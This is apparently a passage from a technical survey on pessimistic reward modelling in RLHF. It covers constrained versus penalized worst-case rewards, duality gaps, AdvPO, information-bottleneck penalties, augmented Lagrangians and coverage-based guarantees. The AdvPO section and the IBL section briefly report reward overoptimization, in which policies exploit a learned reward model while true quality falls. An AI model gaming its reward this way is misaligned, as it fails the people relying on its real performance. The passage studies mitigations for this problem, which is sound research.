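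With the coefficient matched to B, the penalty also ranks B first, as the general result for convex classes implies. The penalized ranking changes at λ = 0.02 and the constrained ranking at ζ = 5. The formula does not convert one threshold into the other for either policy, since at λ = 0.02 the implied radius is 1.25 for A and 11.25 for B.

Suppose the optimizer can mix the two policies and their feature differences are orthogonal in the inverse metric. The constraint still selects B alone, but the penalty with λ = 0.0158 selects a mixture with about 42% of B, because a squared penalty favours spreading a feature difference over several directions. With λ raised to 0.0474, the penalty also selects B alone.

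### Directions the data do not cover

If no comparison tests some direction in feature space, H is zero along it. The reward can then move in that direction without lowering the likelihood, so s is infinite for any policy whose feature difference has a component in that direction. Only the bound on the reward class limits how far the reward moves, however small ζ is or large λ is.

In the earlier example, nobody compared response c. If the class allows c any reward between −1 and 1, independently of the other rewards, and a policy answers c 20% of the time while the baseline never does, then c contributes −0.2 to the worst case. This holds for every radius, including zero, and every positive coefficient. If the designer widens the range to between −5 and 5, the contribution becomes −1, with ζ and λ unchanged.

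Whether the data cover a direction can depend on the baseline. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them tests only the second feature. If the worst case is taken over the first response's total reward, the penalty can grow without limit because that total includes the untested first feature. Subtracting the second response's features as a baseline leaves (0, 1), which the data cover. As a rule of thumb, they recommend subtracting the feature vector that occurs most often in the data.

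To keep the matrix invertible, they add a ridge term, a small multiple of the identity. Its size, which they call λ, is written ρ here because it is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The ridge makes the charge finite without adding any information. In an uncovered direction, a feature difference of one unit has length 1/√ρ in the inverse metric, while the radius of their ellipsoid is at least a constant C times B√ρ, where B is the bound on the length of θ. The factors of √ρ cancel, leaving a charge of at least C·B per unit. With the value of ρ that they suggest, the charge is √2·C·B per unit at every sample size, so it again depends on the bound on the class.

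### When the quadratic approximation fails

The approximation works well on the earlier data, where a won 60 of 100 comparisons. The always-a policy has s = 2.04. At a radius of 1.92, the formula gives λ = 0.104, while the exact value is 0.102. At a radius of 5, it gives 0.065, while the exact value is 0.063.

Suppose now that a wins 99 of the 100. The best-fitting gap is 4.60, and the curvature there is small, so s rises to 10.05. For the same radius of 1.92, the formula gives a worst gap of 2.63 for the always-a policy and a matching coefficient of 0.51, but the exact figures are 3.10 and 0.30. The curvature rises as the gap moves back towards zero, so the likelihood falls faster than the quadratic predicts. Using a coefficient of 0.51 would give an implied radius of only 0.89.

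The error is worse when the worst case raises the gap, as it does for a policy that always answers b with always-a as the baseline. The formula again gives 0.51, because a quadratic is symmetric, but the exact matching coefficient is 1.06. Only one comparison contradicts a larger gap, so by the earlier argument about small coefficients, the penalized problem has no minimum for any λ below 1 unless the class is bounded.

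The shape of the logistic function limits the error of the quadratic approximation. If a reward changes a recorded pair's gap by t, the curvature of the loss on that pair changes by a factor of at most e^|t|. When the worst-case reward moves every recorded gap by no more than 0.1, the true excess loss is within about 11% of the quadratic one. At a fixed radius, these movements shrink as 1/√N when the data grow in fixed proportions, so the approximation improves with more data. At a fixed coefficient, they are proportional to s, so the approximation becomes inaccurate first for the policies furthest from the baseline. For example, policy B at λ = 0.0158 moves the reward three times as far as the radius of 2 allows.

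The formula also requires the best fit to lie in the interior of the class, because when it lies on the boundary, the matching coefficient can stay finite at a radius of zero. If a bound on the class cuts through the ellipsoid {θ : (N/2)uᵀHu ≤ ζ}, subtracting s√(2ζ/N) is more pessimistic than the constrained problem. If training changes the features as well as their weights, as it does in most neural reward models, the formula describes only the last layer with the earlier layers frozen.

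### Ellipsoids with a chosen radius

Pessimistic MLE, the method of Zhu and colleagues, is the constrained problem with an ellipsoid in place of the likelihood set. It fits θ by maximum likelihood, builds an ellipsoid around the estimate, and scores each policy by its estimated value minus the radius times the length of its feature difference. The subtracted term is linear in that length, and the method has no penalty coefficient. Zhu and colleagues also prove that pessimism can be necessary. In a problem with four responses, a policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√N with high probability.

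Their ellipsoid uses the covariance of the recorded feature differences without the weights p(1 − p), so its radius includes κ, the earlier factor for the flattest part of the logistic curve.

*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) restores the curvature weights. Its matrix is the sum of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the comparisons, and its radius no longer contains κ. In the unweighted metric, the error bound improves by a factor of √κ, which can reach 148 if rewards lie between −5 and 5. The policy score is again an estimate minus a radius times a length. The radius corresponds to √(2ζ), apart from the ridge term and the points at which the curvature is evaluated.

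Their ellipsoid is centred near θ̂ rather than exactly on it because, to save computation, they process each comparison once and replace its loss with a quadratic approximation at the current estimate. They tested this method on 30,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using 4,096 features from the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It reached a lower loss and a higher accuracy than ordinary maximum-likelihood training, most clearly with fewer than 10,000 comparisons. These results support the estimator but provide little evidence about the pessimistic score, because the training-stage experiments compared reward models and not the policies trained on them.

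### AdvPO: solving for the multiplier

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO (adversarial policy optimization), which applies such a confidence region to the last layer of a language model's reward model and trains a policy against it. AdvPO keeps the features fixed and lets the last-layer weights range over the ellipsoid uᵀMu ≤ B, where B is now the squared radius. It uses reference responses, such as the preferred ones in the dataset, as the baseline.

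They obtain the multiplier in closed form. They attach λ/2 to the constraint, minimize over the weights, and maximize the result over λ, which gives

λ = √(gᵀM⁻¹g/B).

If M equaled NH and B equaled 2ζ, this would be exactly s/√(2ζN), the matching coefficient derived above. The designer fixes the radius, but the multiplier depends on the current policy's feature difference g, so it changes whenever the policy's average features do. Substituting the multiplier back gives a penalty of √B times the length of g, which is linear as in the other constrained methods.

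The matrix M is a ridge term plus the sum of eeᵀ over the features e of every response in the preference data, chosen or rejected. Unlike NH, it contains neither the differences between compared responses nor the curvature weights. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them gives no information about the first feature. M still grows along that feature with every record, because both responses have it. For a policy whose feature difference from the baseline is (1, 0), s is infinite, but AdvPO's penalty, ignoring the ridge term, is √(B/N). This is 0.12 for B = 15 and N = 1,000, and it goes to zero as uninformative comparisons accumulate.

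The choice of M also makes the confidence region small in terms of likelihood. The curvature of the loss on one pair is at most 1/4, and a squared difference is at most twice the sum of the squares, so if the last layer is at its maximum-likelihood weights, no reward in the region has an excess loss above B/4. Zhang and colleagues tried B = 1, 5, 10 and 15, which limits the excess loss to 3.75 at the largest setting. The chi-squared rule gives a radius of roughly 2,100 for 4,096 free weights, the size of the last layer in their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They tune B instead of computing it from a confidence level, looking for a value at which the estimated uncertainty levels off late in training and the reward on held-out prompts is high.

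In experiments, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this task, kept raising the learned reward while the score from a larger "gold" reward model fell. AdvPO largely prevented this fall. In separate runs on human preferences, judges compared responses to 100 Reddit summarization prompts and preferred AdvPO's to PPO's in 75% of cases and PPO's in 18%. Much of that margin came from the reference responses, since the figures were 55% and 39% against a version of PPO that also used them. The experiments did not compare AdvPO with the same objective using a constant multiplier, so they do not show how much recalculating the multiplier contributes.

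They did compare AdvPO with a method that penalizes each response for its own uncertainty. For the same ellipsoid, the per-response penalty is always at least as large, because AdvPO penalizes the length of the average feature difference, while the other method penalizes the average of the lengths. For example, if a policy splits its answers evenly between two responses with opposite feature differences, the average difference is zero and so is AdvPO's penalty. Any reward that lowers one response raises the other by the same amount. The per-response penalty assumes the worst case for both responses at once, which is impossible under a single linear reward.

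### Is an information-bottleneck penalty a form of pessimism?

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) also use a per-response penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, but make a stronger claim, calling theirs theoretically equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning. They train a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a short vector meant to retain only what predicts preferences. They observed that responses which exploit the reward model tend to lie far from those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, where reinforcement learning starts. Their regularizer, IBL, therefore subtracts γ times a response's Mahalanobis distance from the SFT average, the distance measured in units of the SFT responses' own spread.

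The claim holds for a single response if, as the paper assumes, the reward is linear in the compressed features, the features average zero, and the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the SFT distribution. The covariance of feature differences is then twice the SFT covariance, so the confidence ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood weights has the same shape as the ellipsoid that defines the Mahalanobis distance D. Let u be the difference between a weight vector and the maximum-likelihood weights, and let S be the sum of the outer products of N SFT feature vectors. If the ellipsoid is the set where uᵀSu ≤ B, the lowest reward in it is the estimated reward minus √(B/N)·D.

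The coefficient in the equivalence is therefore γ = √(B/N). If the two options in each compared pair are about equally likely to be preferred, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, so a likelihood radius of ζ corresponds to B = 4ζ and γ = 2√(ζ/N). For N = 1,000 and ζ = 2, γ is about 0.09.

This γ multiplies a distance, not a squared distance, so holding it fixed amounts to holding the radius fixed. Holding the penalty coefficient λ fixed would instead produce a penalty on D², and the λ that matches a fixed γ would be proportional to D for each response. IBL thus corresponds to the constraint, although it looks like a penalty in the training objective.

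The equivalence fails for a whole policy because IBL averages the distances of individual responses. This gives a lower bound, which can be loose, on the policy's worst-case value over the ellipsoid. The SFT model is the clearest example. When it is the baseline, its feature difference is zero, so the constraint gives it no penalty. But its responses scatter around their own average, with a mean squared distance equal to the number of dimensions. For 100 roughly Gaussian dimensions, IBL penalizes the SFT model by about 10γ, and a policy confined to responses near the average would receive a smaller penalty.

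The experiments also depart from the assumptions. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so any feature that reflects the prompt is correlated between them and partly cancels in the difference. The SFT covariance therefore overstates how much the comparisons reveal about that feature, much as AdvPO's M does. The reward model is a small neural network on top of the compressed features, not a linear function. The comparisons come from existing Anthropic datasets, while the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT conversations, so the compared responses were not sampled from the SFT models.

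IBL may still work well because exploitative responses were outliers, which is the observation that first motivated it. With Llama2-7B and GPT-4 as the judge, adding IBL won 39% of comparisons and lost 16% on harmlessness prompts against the same reward model without it. On helpfulness prompts, it won 28% and lost 24%.

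## A small nonconvex class: when no coefficient matches

Suppose a designer trains three reward models on the same comparisons and lets the reward class consist of just those three. The class is not convex, because it leaves out every average of its members. For a policy P, the three rewards compare as follows:

| Reward | Excess loss Λ | Relative value V of policy P |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0 | 1.0 |
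| Mild | 2 | 0.8 |
| Harsh | 6 | −0.5 |

At a radius of 3, the confidence set contains the best fit and the mild reward. The mild reward gives P the lower value, 0.8, so it is the worst-case reward.

No penalty coefficient selects the mild reward. The penalized objectives are 1.0 for the best fit, 0.8 + 2λ for the mild reward and −0.5 + 6λ for the harsh one. The mild reward has a lower objective than the best fit only if λ is below 0.1, and a lower one than the harsh reward only if λ is above 0.325. The penalty selects the harsh reward when λ is below 0.25 and the best fit when it is above. A designer who searches for the coefficient by raising and lowering λ will converge on 0.25 and see only implied radii of 0 and 6.

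Everett's theorem still holds, since each of those rewards is a worst case for the radius it implies, but it doesn't cover a radius of 3.

### How large the gap is

At ζ = 3, the weak-duality bound is the penalized minimum minus 3λ. It equals −0.5 + 3λ for λ up to 0.25 and 1.0 − 3λ above that, so its maximum is 0.25, at λ = 0.25. The true worst case is 0.8, so the duality gap is 0.55.

| Radius ζ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case value | Best penalized bound | Duality gap | Matching coefficients |
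|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best fit | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 or more |
| 3 | mild | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.55 | none |
| 5 | mild | 0.8 | −0.25 | 1.05 | none |
| 6 | harsh | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 |

The row for ζ = 1 shows that a duality gap can exist even when some penalty coefficient selects the right reward. No λ gives a tight bound at that radius, because the bound subtracts λζ even though the best fit uses none of the allowance of 1.

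In Boyd and Vandenberghe's picture, the mild reward lies above the lower edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points. The line through the best fit and the harsh reward has slope −0.25 and a height of 0.5 at an excess loss of 2. The mild reward is 0.3 above that line, so any line moved up from below meets one of the other two rewards first. A penalty can select only points on the lower edge of the hull.

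Operations researchers found the same limit soon after Everett's paper, in capital budgeting problems where a firm must accept each project in full or reject it. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* shows that multipliers can produce an optimal plan only if the plan is an extreme point, or corner, of the convex set defined by the linear constraints.

### The bound as a worst case over mixtures

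The figure of 0.25 can be explained using mixtures, which assign probabilities to the rewards in the class. Let W̄(π, ζ) be the lowest average value of any mixture whose average excess loss is at most ζ. For ζ > 0, the best penalized bound equals W̄(π, ζ), and the proof takes two steps.

First, for any λ and any mixture with average excess loss at most ζ, the penalized minimum is at most the mixture's average of V + λΛ, which is at most its average value plus λζ. Subtracting λζ shows that no penalized bound exceeds W̄(π, ζ).

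For the other direction, mixtures can reach every point in the convex hull, so W̄ is convex in ζ even when W is not. By the supporting-line argument for convex classes, there is then a λ such that V + λΛ ≥ W̄(π, ζ) + λζ for every mixture, and therefore for every single reward. At that λ, the penalized bound is at least W̄(π, ζ).

At ζ = 3, the worst mixture puts half its weight on the best fit and half on the harsh reward, which gives an average excess loss of 3 and an average value of 0.25. The bound is valid because each reward in the confidence set also counts as a mixture. It is too pessimistic because the worst mixture includes the harsh reward, whose excess loss of 6 puts it outside the confidence set.

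The average of the two reward functions also gives P a value of 0.25, and its excess loss is at most 3 because the log-loss is convex. The gap exists because the class does not contain this average. If it did, the constrained worst case would be 0.25 or lower.

The same obstruction appears in constrained learning more generally. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, note that the slopes of the penalized minimum at a given multiplier form the convex hull of the constraint values of all the tied minimizers. In the example, the tie at λ = 0.25 produces every slope from 0 to 6, including 3, though no tied reward has an excess loss of 3. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, state that without convexity, multipliers determine an average of constraint values over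 several near-minimizers, not the value for any one of them. They trace the randomized classifiers common in the fairness literature to this problem. An engineer can deploy such a classifier by drawing a model at random for each prediction, but in a pessimistic evaluation the random draw would sometimes pick a reward that the designer meant to exclude.

### Can the penalty still find the right policy?

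A designer might care only whether training ends at the right policy, not which reward the inner problem returns. Training sometimes does end at the right policy, but a second policy, Q, illustrates how it may not. Q's relative values are 1.05 under the best fit, 0.7 under the mild reward and 0.3 under the harsh one.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case at ζ = 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Best penalized bound at ζ = 3 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
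| Penalized score at λ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Penalized score at λ = 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Penalized score at λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

The constraint selects P, while the penalty selects Q at every coefficient, including those not in the table. For small λ, the harsh reward lowers P's value much more than Q's. For large λ, both policies are evaluated under the best-fit reward, where Q is slightly ahead. If mixtures of the two policies are allowed, the constraint still selects P alone, while the penalty gives P a share of at most 25%, at λ ≈ 0.156.

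Maximizing jointly over the policy and λ solves the constrained problem when the class is convex. Here it selects Q, with a bound of 0.6. Q is still a safe choice, since its true worst case is better than this bound, but it ranks second at the chosen radius.

Unlike P, Q has matching coefficients. Under Q the three points form a convex curve, and any λ between 0.1 and 0.175 selects the mild reward. Whether the curve is convex can therefore depend on the policy, even with the same class and data, so the result of a convexity check at the start of training may not hold for later policies.

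### Nonconvex weights and nonconvex rewards

The duality gap depends only on which pairs of excess loss and value the reward class can produce. Rewriting the same functions with different weights leaves those pairs unchanged, so a neural reward model need not have a gap just because it is nonconvex in its weights. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) argues roughly that, because fine-tuning a language model isn't convex in the parameters, the minimizer at the best multiplier need not be related to the constrained solution. This is right as a warning, but nonconvexity in the parameters doesn't by itself create a gap.

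For example, in the 60-out-of-100 case, a network could compute the reward gap as a product w₁w₂, with both weights between −1 and 1. The weights (0.64, 0.64) and (−0.64, −0.64) both give the best-fitting gap of 0.41. Their average, (0, 0), gives a gap of 0 and an excess loss of 2.01, so the loss is not convex in the weights. But the network can produce every gap from −1 to 1, which is a convex set, and λ ≈ 0.102 still matches a radius of 1.92.

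A convex set of weights can also produce a nonconvex set of rewards. Suppose annotators compared a and b 48 times and split evenly. A network with a single weight w between −1 and 1 sets r(a) − r(b) = w and r(c) − r(b) = −w⁴. The policy always answers c and the baseline always answers b. As |w| grows from 0 to 1, the excess loss rises from 0 to about 5.77 and the policy's value falls from 0 to −1. Plotted against excess loss, the value forms a curve that bulges upward, so a line from below touches only its ends. At ζ = 3, the true worst case is −0.26 and the best penalized bound is −0.52. This class is smooth and has infinitely many members, but no coefficient matches any radius strictly between 0 and 5.77. In the three-reward class, the best fit had matching coefficients for radii up to 2.

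### How rich must a class be?

The reward functions that a real network can represent also form a nonconvex class, but a less sparse one than in these examples. A large network may be able to closely approximate every average of the functions in its class, in which case the gap should be small. How close must these approximations be for the gap to be negligible?

Suppose that for every average of rewards in the class, some member of the class differs from it by at most ν on every response. Replacing the average by that member changes two quantities:

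- The relative value is a difference of two expectations, each of which moves by at most ν, so it shifts by at most 2ν.
- The gap on each recorded comparison moves by at most 2ν. The slope of the log-loss never exceeds 1 in size, so the summed loss shifts by at most 2νN.

Now take the worst mixture at a slightly smaller radius, ζ − 2νN, and average its rewards into one function. That function has the mixture's value and, by convexity, no more than its average excess loss. The nearby member of the class then has an excess loss of at most ζ, so it belongs to the confidence set, and therefore

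W(π, ζ) ≤ W̄(π, ζ − 2νN) + 2ν.

W̄ is convex, so moving its radius back up to ζ lowers it by at most 2νN times its steepness at the smaller radius. Writing λ′ for that steepness gives

duality gap ≤ 2ν(1 + λ′N).

The argument works only if 2νN < ζ, since otherwise the smaller radius is zero or negative. With N = 60,000 comparisons and ζ = 2, ν must be under about 0.000017. The bfloat16 number format, common in training language models, rounds a score between 1 and 2 to the nearest multiple of 1/128, so the rounding error can reach 0.0039, more than 200 times the limit.

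Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee a negligible gap either. If ν = 0.000008, about half the limit, and λ′ follows the linear-reward formula for a policy with s = 1, the bound on the gap is about 0.0027. A radius of 2 deducts about 0.0082 in total from the policy's value, so the bound is about a third of the deduction. More data make this worse at a fixed radius, because the required accuracy scales as 1/N.

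This is a weakness in the guarantee, and the actual gap may be much smaller than the bound. The bound assumes that all 60,000 errors push the loss in the same direction. Near the true reward, the slopes of the log-loss are mostly noise from the annotators' choices and average out to about zero. If the approximation errors are unrelated to that noise, the summed loss shifts by roughly ν√N, plus at most ν²N/2 from the curvature. At ν = 0.001, the two terms are about 0.25 and 0.03, compared with a worst case of 120. Whether a trained network's errors are unrelated to the noise is an empirical question, and overfitting is one reason to doubt that they are.

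### Near-zero gaps in constrained learning

The best-known results of this kind concern classifiers that must satisfy requirements such as fairness. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) minimize one expected loss over a parametrized class of functions while keeping other expected losses below fixed limits. They warn that there may be no set of penalty weights that yields the constrained solution, and they bound how much worse a learner can do by using multipliers anyway.

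Their proof first enlarges the class to its closed convex hull. The enlarged problem has no duality gap if some function satisfies the constraints strictly and either of two conditions holds. The first is that all the losses are convex in the function's output. The second allows nonconvex losses but requires a finite set of labels, an input distribution with no point masses, and a "decomposable" hull, meaning that a function that equals one member of the hull on any region of inputs and another member elsewhere is also in the hull. Returning to the original class then introduces a duality gap of at most (1 + ‖μ‖₁)Mν, where M bounds the slope of the losses, ν is the average approximation error and ‖μ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tightened problem. This bound also requires the original class to contain a function that satisfies the constraints by a margin of more than Mν.

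This result transfers to the value of a worst-case reward, and it leads back to the bound above. The convex condition applies because the inner problem's objective is linear in the reward and its only constraint is a limit on a convex loss. A comparison uses two outputs of the reward function, so M is 2. The constraint limits an average, so its level here is ζ/N, and the multiplier for an average is λN. Requiring Mν to be below ζ/N gives the earlier limit on ν. The theorem is most useful when the permitted average loss is a fixed tolerance like 0.01, but at ζ = 2 and N = 60,000 the tolerance is only 0.000033.

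Averaging the error relaxes the requirement slightly, since ν no longer has to hold on every response. But the average is taken over the evaluated policy's responses as well as the comparisons, so the class has to approximate averages well for every policy that training reaches.

The condition for nonconvex losses doesn't apply here, because it forbids point masses and a dataset of recorded comparisons consists entirely of them. A decomposable class of rewards would also defeat the purpose of pessimism. It would contain a reward that equals the best fit on every recorded response and the lowest allowed score everywhere else, with no loss of likelihood. Any new responses a policy wrote would then all get the lowest score at every radius, and the gap would vanish only because the confidence set no longer distinguished between them. Rahimi and colleagues obtain a zero gap in value for losses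 that needn't be convex by using kernel classes, which are not decomposable but can approximate a decomposable class to any accuracy. The log-likelihood is already convex in the reward, so allowing nonconvex losses gains nothing here, and the richness of the kernel classes causes the same problem for pessimism.

A small gap in value also does not determine which reward the penalty selects. In their setting, Elenter and colleagues prove that at the best multiplier, every minimizer of the penalized problem nearly reproduces the constraint values of the ideal solution, without randomization. Their proof requires the objective to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Relative value is linear in the reward, so its curvature constant is zero. Their bound divides by that constant and is therefore infinite. The log-loss adds some curvature,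 but only along the pairs that annotators compared. The guarantee therefore does not apply here, and a penalized reward could have nearly the right value but the wrong implied radius.

Their experiment is encouraging about rich classes, but it also shows how erratic single solutions can be. They trained a two-layer network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, to predict reoffending while limiting its sensitivity to gender and race. After accuracy settled, at least one constraint was violated in 85% of the remaining iterations. The final network still did about as well as one drawn at random from the whole sequence, and increasing the model's capacity cut the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. These figures are not estimates for reward models, whose constraint is far tighter per example.

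### When the optimizer misses the minimum

Everything so far assumes that the inner problem is solved exactly. In practice, a gradient method may stop at a point other than the minimum, and the result can look like a duality gap. Elenter and colleagues assume an optimizer that always gets within a fixed error of the minimum. Hounie and colleagues take only a few gradient steps before each update of the multipliers, because solving the inner problem fully every time would take too much computation.

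The product network w₁w₂ has no duality gap, but its training can easily fail. If it starts at (0, 0) with λ = 0.2, gradient descent never moves, because the derivative with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight and both are zero. The designer observes a gap of 0 and an excess loss of 2.01, and concludes that λ = 0.2 implies a radius of about 2. The actual minimizer has a gap of 0.20 and an excess loss of 0.51. The class of three rewards is the reverse case, since a designer can find its minimum by checking three numbers but the gap of 0.55 remains.

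A duality gap makes the reported bound too low, whereas an optimizer that stops above the minimum makes it too high, possibly above the true worst case. With policy P, λ = 0.05 and ζ = 3, the correct bound is −0.35 and the true worst case is 0.8, but an optimizer stuck at the best fit would report 1.0 − 0.15 = 0.85. Reporting too high a bound is the more dangerous error for a method meant to be cautious. Restarting the inner problem from different weights at the same λ can expose this error, because any restart that reaches a lower objective proves that the earlier run had not reached the minimum.

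### Charging only for the excess

A penalty can recover the mild reward if it leaves losses inside the radius free and charges only for the rest:

minimize V(π, r) + μ·max(0, Λ(r) − ζ).

At ζ = 3 the objectives for policy P are 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5 + 3μ. The mild reward has the lowest objective for every μ above 1.3/3, or about 0.433. Optimization researchers call this an exact penalty, because a finite coefficient reproduces the constrained solution exactly. It also works for the one-weight network, where any μ above about 0.27 selects the worst case of radius 3.

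Unlike a matching coefficient, μ only has to be large enough. With μ = 0.45, the scores of P and Q are 0.8 and 0.7, the same as under the constraint. This also helps with convex classes, where the supporting line shows that any μ above a policy's matching coefficient works, so a single value can serve many policies. In the linear-reward example, the two policies needed coefficients of 0.0158 and 0.0474 for a radius of 2, and a penalty of 0.05 per unit of excess selects the correct reward for both.

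The drawback is that the designer must now choose ζ, which a fixed coefficient had seemed to make unnecessary, and must know the log-likelihood of the best fit to measure the excess. The required μ can also be large, since it depends on how much a policy's value can fall just outside the radius. For example, at ζ = 5.9, the harsh reward exceeds the limit by only 0.1, and μ must be above 13.

The excess charge also makes optimization harder. An ordinary penalty is a sum over comparisons, so a gradient step computed from a few of them is right on average. The excess charge depends on whether the total is above ζ, which is hard to determine from a small batch. Near the best fit, the quadratic approximation puts the sampling error of an excess loss estimated from m randomly chosen comparisons at about √(2ζN/m), even after subtracting the best fit's loss on the same comparisons. For ζ = 2, N =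 60,000 and m = 64, this is about 61, thirty times the radius, so a reliable step needs nearly a full pass over the data. The slope also jumps at the boundary, where the solution usually lies, and a small step across it can reverse the direction of the next one.

### Augmented Lagrangians

A smooth relative of the exact penalty keeps the ordinary linear charge and adds a quadratic one. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, study this "augmented Lagrangian" for constrained learning. Applied to a reward, with a coefficient λ and a curvature α, their objective becomes

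V(π, r) + λ(Λ(r) − ζ) + α(Λ(r) − ζ)²,

except that once Λ(r) falls below ζ by more than λ/(2α), the added terms stay constant at −λ²/(4α). In the picture, a parabola now rises from below in place of a straight line, and a sufficiently narrow parabola can reach into a dent. For policy P at ζ = 3, setting λ = 0 and α to anything above 0.145 selects the mild reward and gives a bound of exactly 0.8.

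In classes without such wide spacing between rewards, the linear term is needed too. In the 60-out-of-100 example with a radius of 1.92, the excess loss overshoots the radius by about 0.05 under the quadratic penalty alone with α = 1, because that penalty is nearly flat just beyond the boundary. Adding the linear term with the matching coefficient, λ = 0.102, removes the overshoot.

Boero and colleagues prove that the duality gap closes without convexity if the losses are continuous, the objective is bounded below and the nearly feasible solutions with good objective values form a closed and bounded set. The best multipliers may then exist only as a limit. To guarantee finite multipliers, they also assume that the functions have two continuous derivatives, the constraint gradients are linearly independent and a strictly positive curvature condition holds at the solution. Many networks violate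 the curvature condition. In the product network, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the reward unchanged, so the objective has zero curvature along that direction.

On the COMPAS data, their method produced steadier multipliers than the ordinary Lagrangian. Changing a person's recorded gender altered 1.5% of the final network's predictions instead of 7.6%. Hounie and colleagues applied augmented Lagrangians to small language models with constraints on individual examples. They held α fixed and reported little sensitivity to its value, although there is no theoretical way to know in advance how large it must be. Rahimi and colleagues warn that tuning α alongside the multipliers is prone to ill-conditioning. The batch problem also recurs for a reward. Hounie and colleagues can use batches because they have a separate quadratic term for each example, but a likelihood radius requires squaring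 one large sum.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022) come closest to this setting in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, where they also learn a cautious policy from a fixed dataset. Their method learns weights that convert the data distribution into the distribution of a new policy's actions, subject to the constraint that the result is a valid distribution. The usual alternative adds a penalty that keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data. In problems where the best action depends on context, they give an instance where that penalty converges more slowly than 1/√N at any strength, because a weak penalty doesn't enforce validity and a strong one biases the policy. The augmented Lagrangian achieves the 1/√N rate. However, their constraint is on the weights rather than on the likelihood of a reward, and the problem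 it fixes comes from sampling error rather than from nonconvexity in the set of rewards. The paper supports the augmented Lagrangian as a practical tool for offline learning but doesn't test it on a likelihood radius.

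## Published guarantees for the constraint and the penalty

The comparisons so far take the dataset as given. A statistical guarantee treats it as one random draw. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model under a true reward r*, the guarantee bounds how much less the trained policy can earn under r* than a good target policy. Zhan and colleagues proved such a bound for the constraint in 2023, and Liu and colleagues proved one for the penalty in 2024. Both bounds shrink like 1/√N, but they depend differently on how well the data cover the target policy.

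### The coverage coefficient

Both papers measure coverage in the same way. For a reward r, let z(r) be the root-mean-square error of its reward gaps on pairs drawn as the preference data were. The coverage coefficient of a target policy π is

C = the maximum over r in the class of [V(π, r*) − V(π, r)] / z(r),

or zero if that maximum is negative. It limits how wrong a reward can be about the target when it is nearly right about the recorded pairs.

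When every record compares a with b and the baseline always answers b, C is 1 for a target that always answers a and 0.5 for a target that answers a half the time. If only one record in a hundred compares a with b, and a reward can be wrong about that pair while being right about all others, C for the first target rises to 10. C is infinite for a target that relies on a response nobody compared, and zero for the baseline itself.

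Zhan and colleagues bound C when the baseline is one of the two distributions that produced the compared responses. In that case, C is at most the square root of the largest ratio, over all responses, of the target's probability to the other distribution's probability. If the largest ratio is 100, C ≤ 10. For linear rewards, with z averaged over the recorded pairs, C is at most the length of the policy's feature difference in the metric of Zhu and colleagues. That length is s without the weights p(1 − p).

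### FREEHAND: an error linear in C

FREEHAND solves the constrained problem with a radius proportional to log(M/δ), where M is the bracketing number of the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's shortfall against the target is at most

C·κ·√(c·log(M/δ)/N),

where κ is the earlier factor for the flattest part of the logistic curve, taken over the possible gaps, and c is an unspecified constant. The theorem assumes that r* belongs to the class and that rewards are bounded.

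The proof first shows that, with high probability, the confidence set contains r* and every reward in it has z(r) no larger than κ√(c·log(M/δ)/N). Because r* is in the set, the trained policy's true relative value is at least its worst-case value. That worst-case value is at least the target's worst-case value, because training maximized it. The trained policy therefore falls short of the target by at most the target's true value minus the target's value under its own worst-case reward. This difference is that reward's error on the target, so it is at most C times the same reward's error on the data.

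C appears only in this last step. The algorithm never uses it, so for one run with one radius, the bound holds for every target policy at once, each with its own C. A designer doesn't need to know which good policies the data cover.

Setting the target equal to the baseline gives C = 0, so the trained policy is at least as good as the baseline whenever the set contains r*. Zhan and colleagues recommend a data distribution as the baseline partly for this reason.

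They also prove that the growth with C is unavoidable in the worst case. In their construction, one response appears rarely in the data and has a true reward of either ½ + x or ½ − x, while the alternative always earns ½. If the target chooses the rare response F times as often as it appears in the data, the comparisons cannot reliably distinguish the two cases when x is about √(F/N), so any method loses an amount of that order in at least one case. Since C can be as large as √F, FREEHAND's bound has nearly the best possible dependence on C and N when N is large.

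The theorem applies to sequences of actions as well as single responses. Annotators compare whole sequences, so coverage of the individual steps isn't enough. Suppose there are two steps with actions u and v, and the data contain only the sequences uv and vu, so each action appears at each step. Both sequences total 1 whether u earns 1 per step and v earns nothing, or the reverse. Comparing them therefore can't show whether uu or vv is the best sequence, however many comparisons are collected.

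### A guarantee for the penalized version

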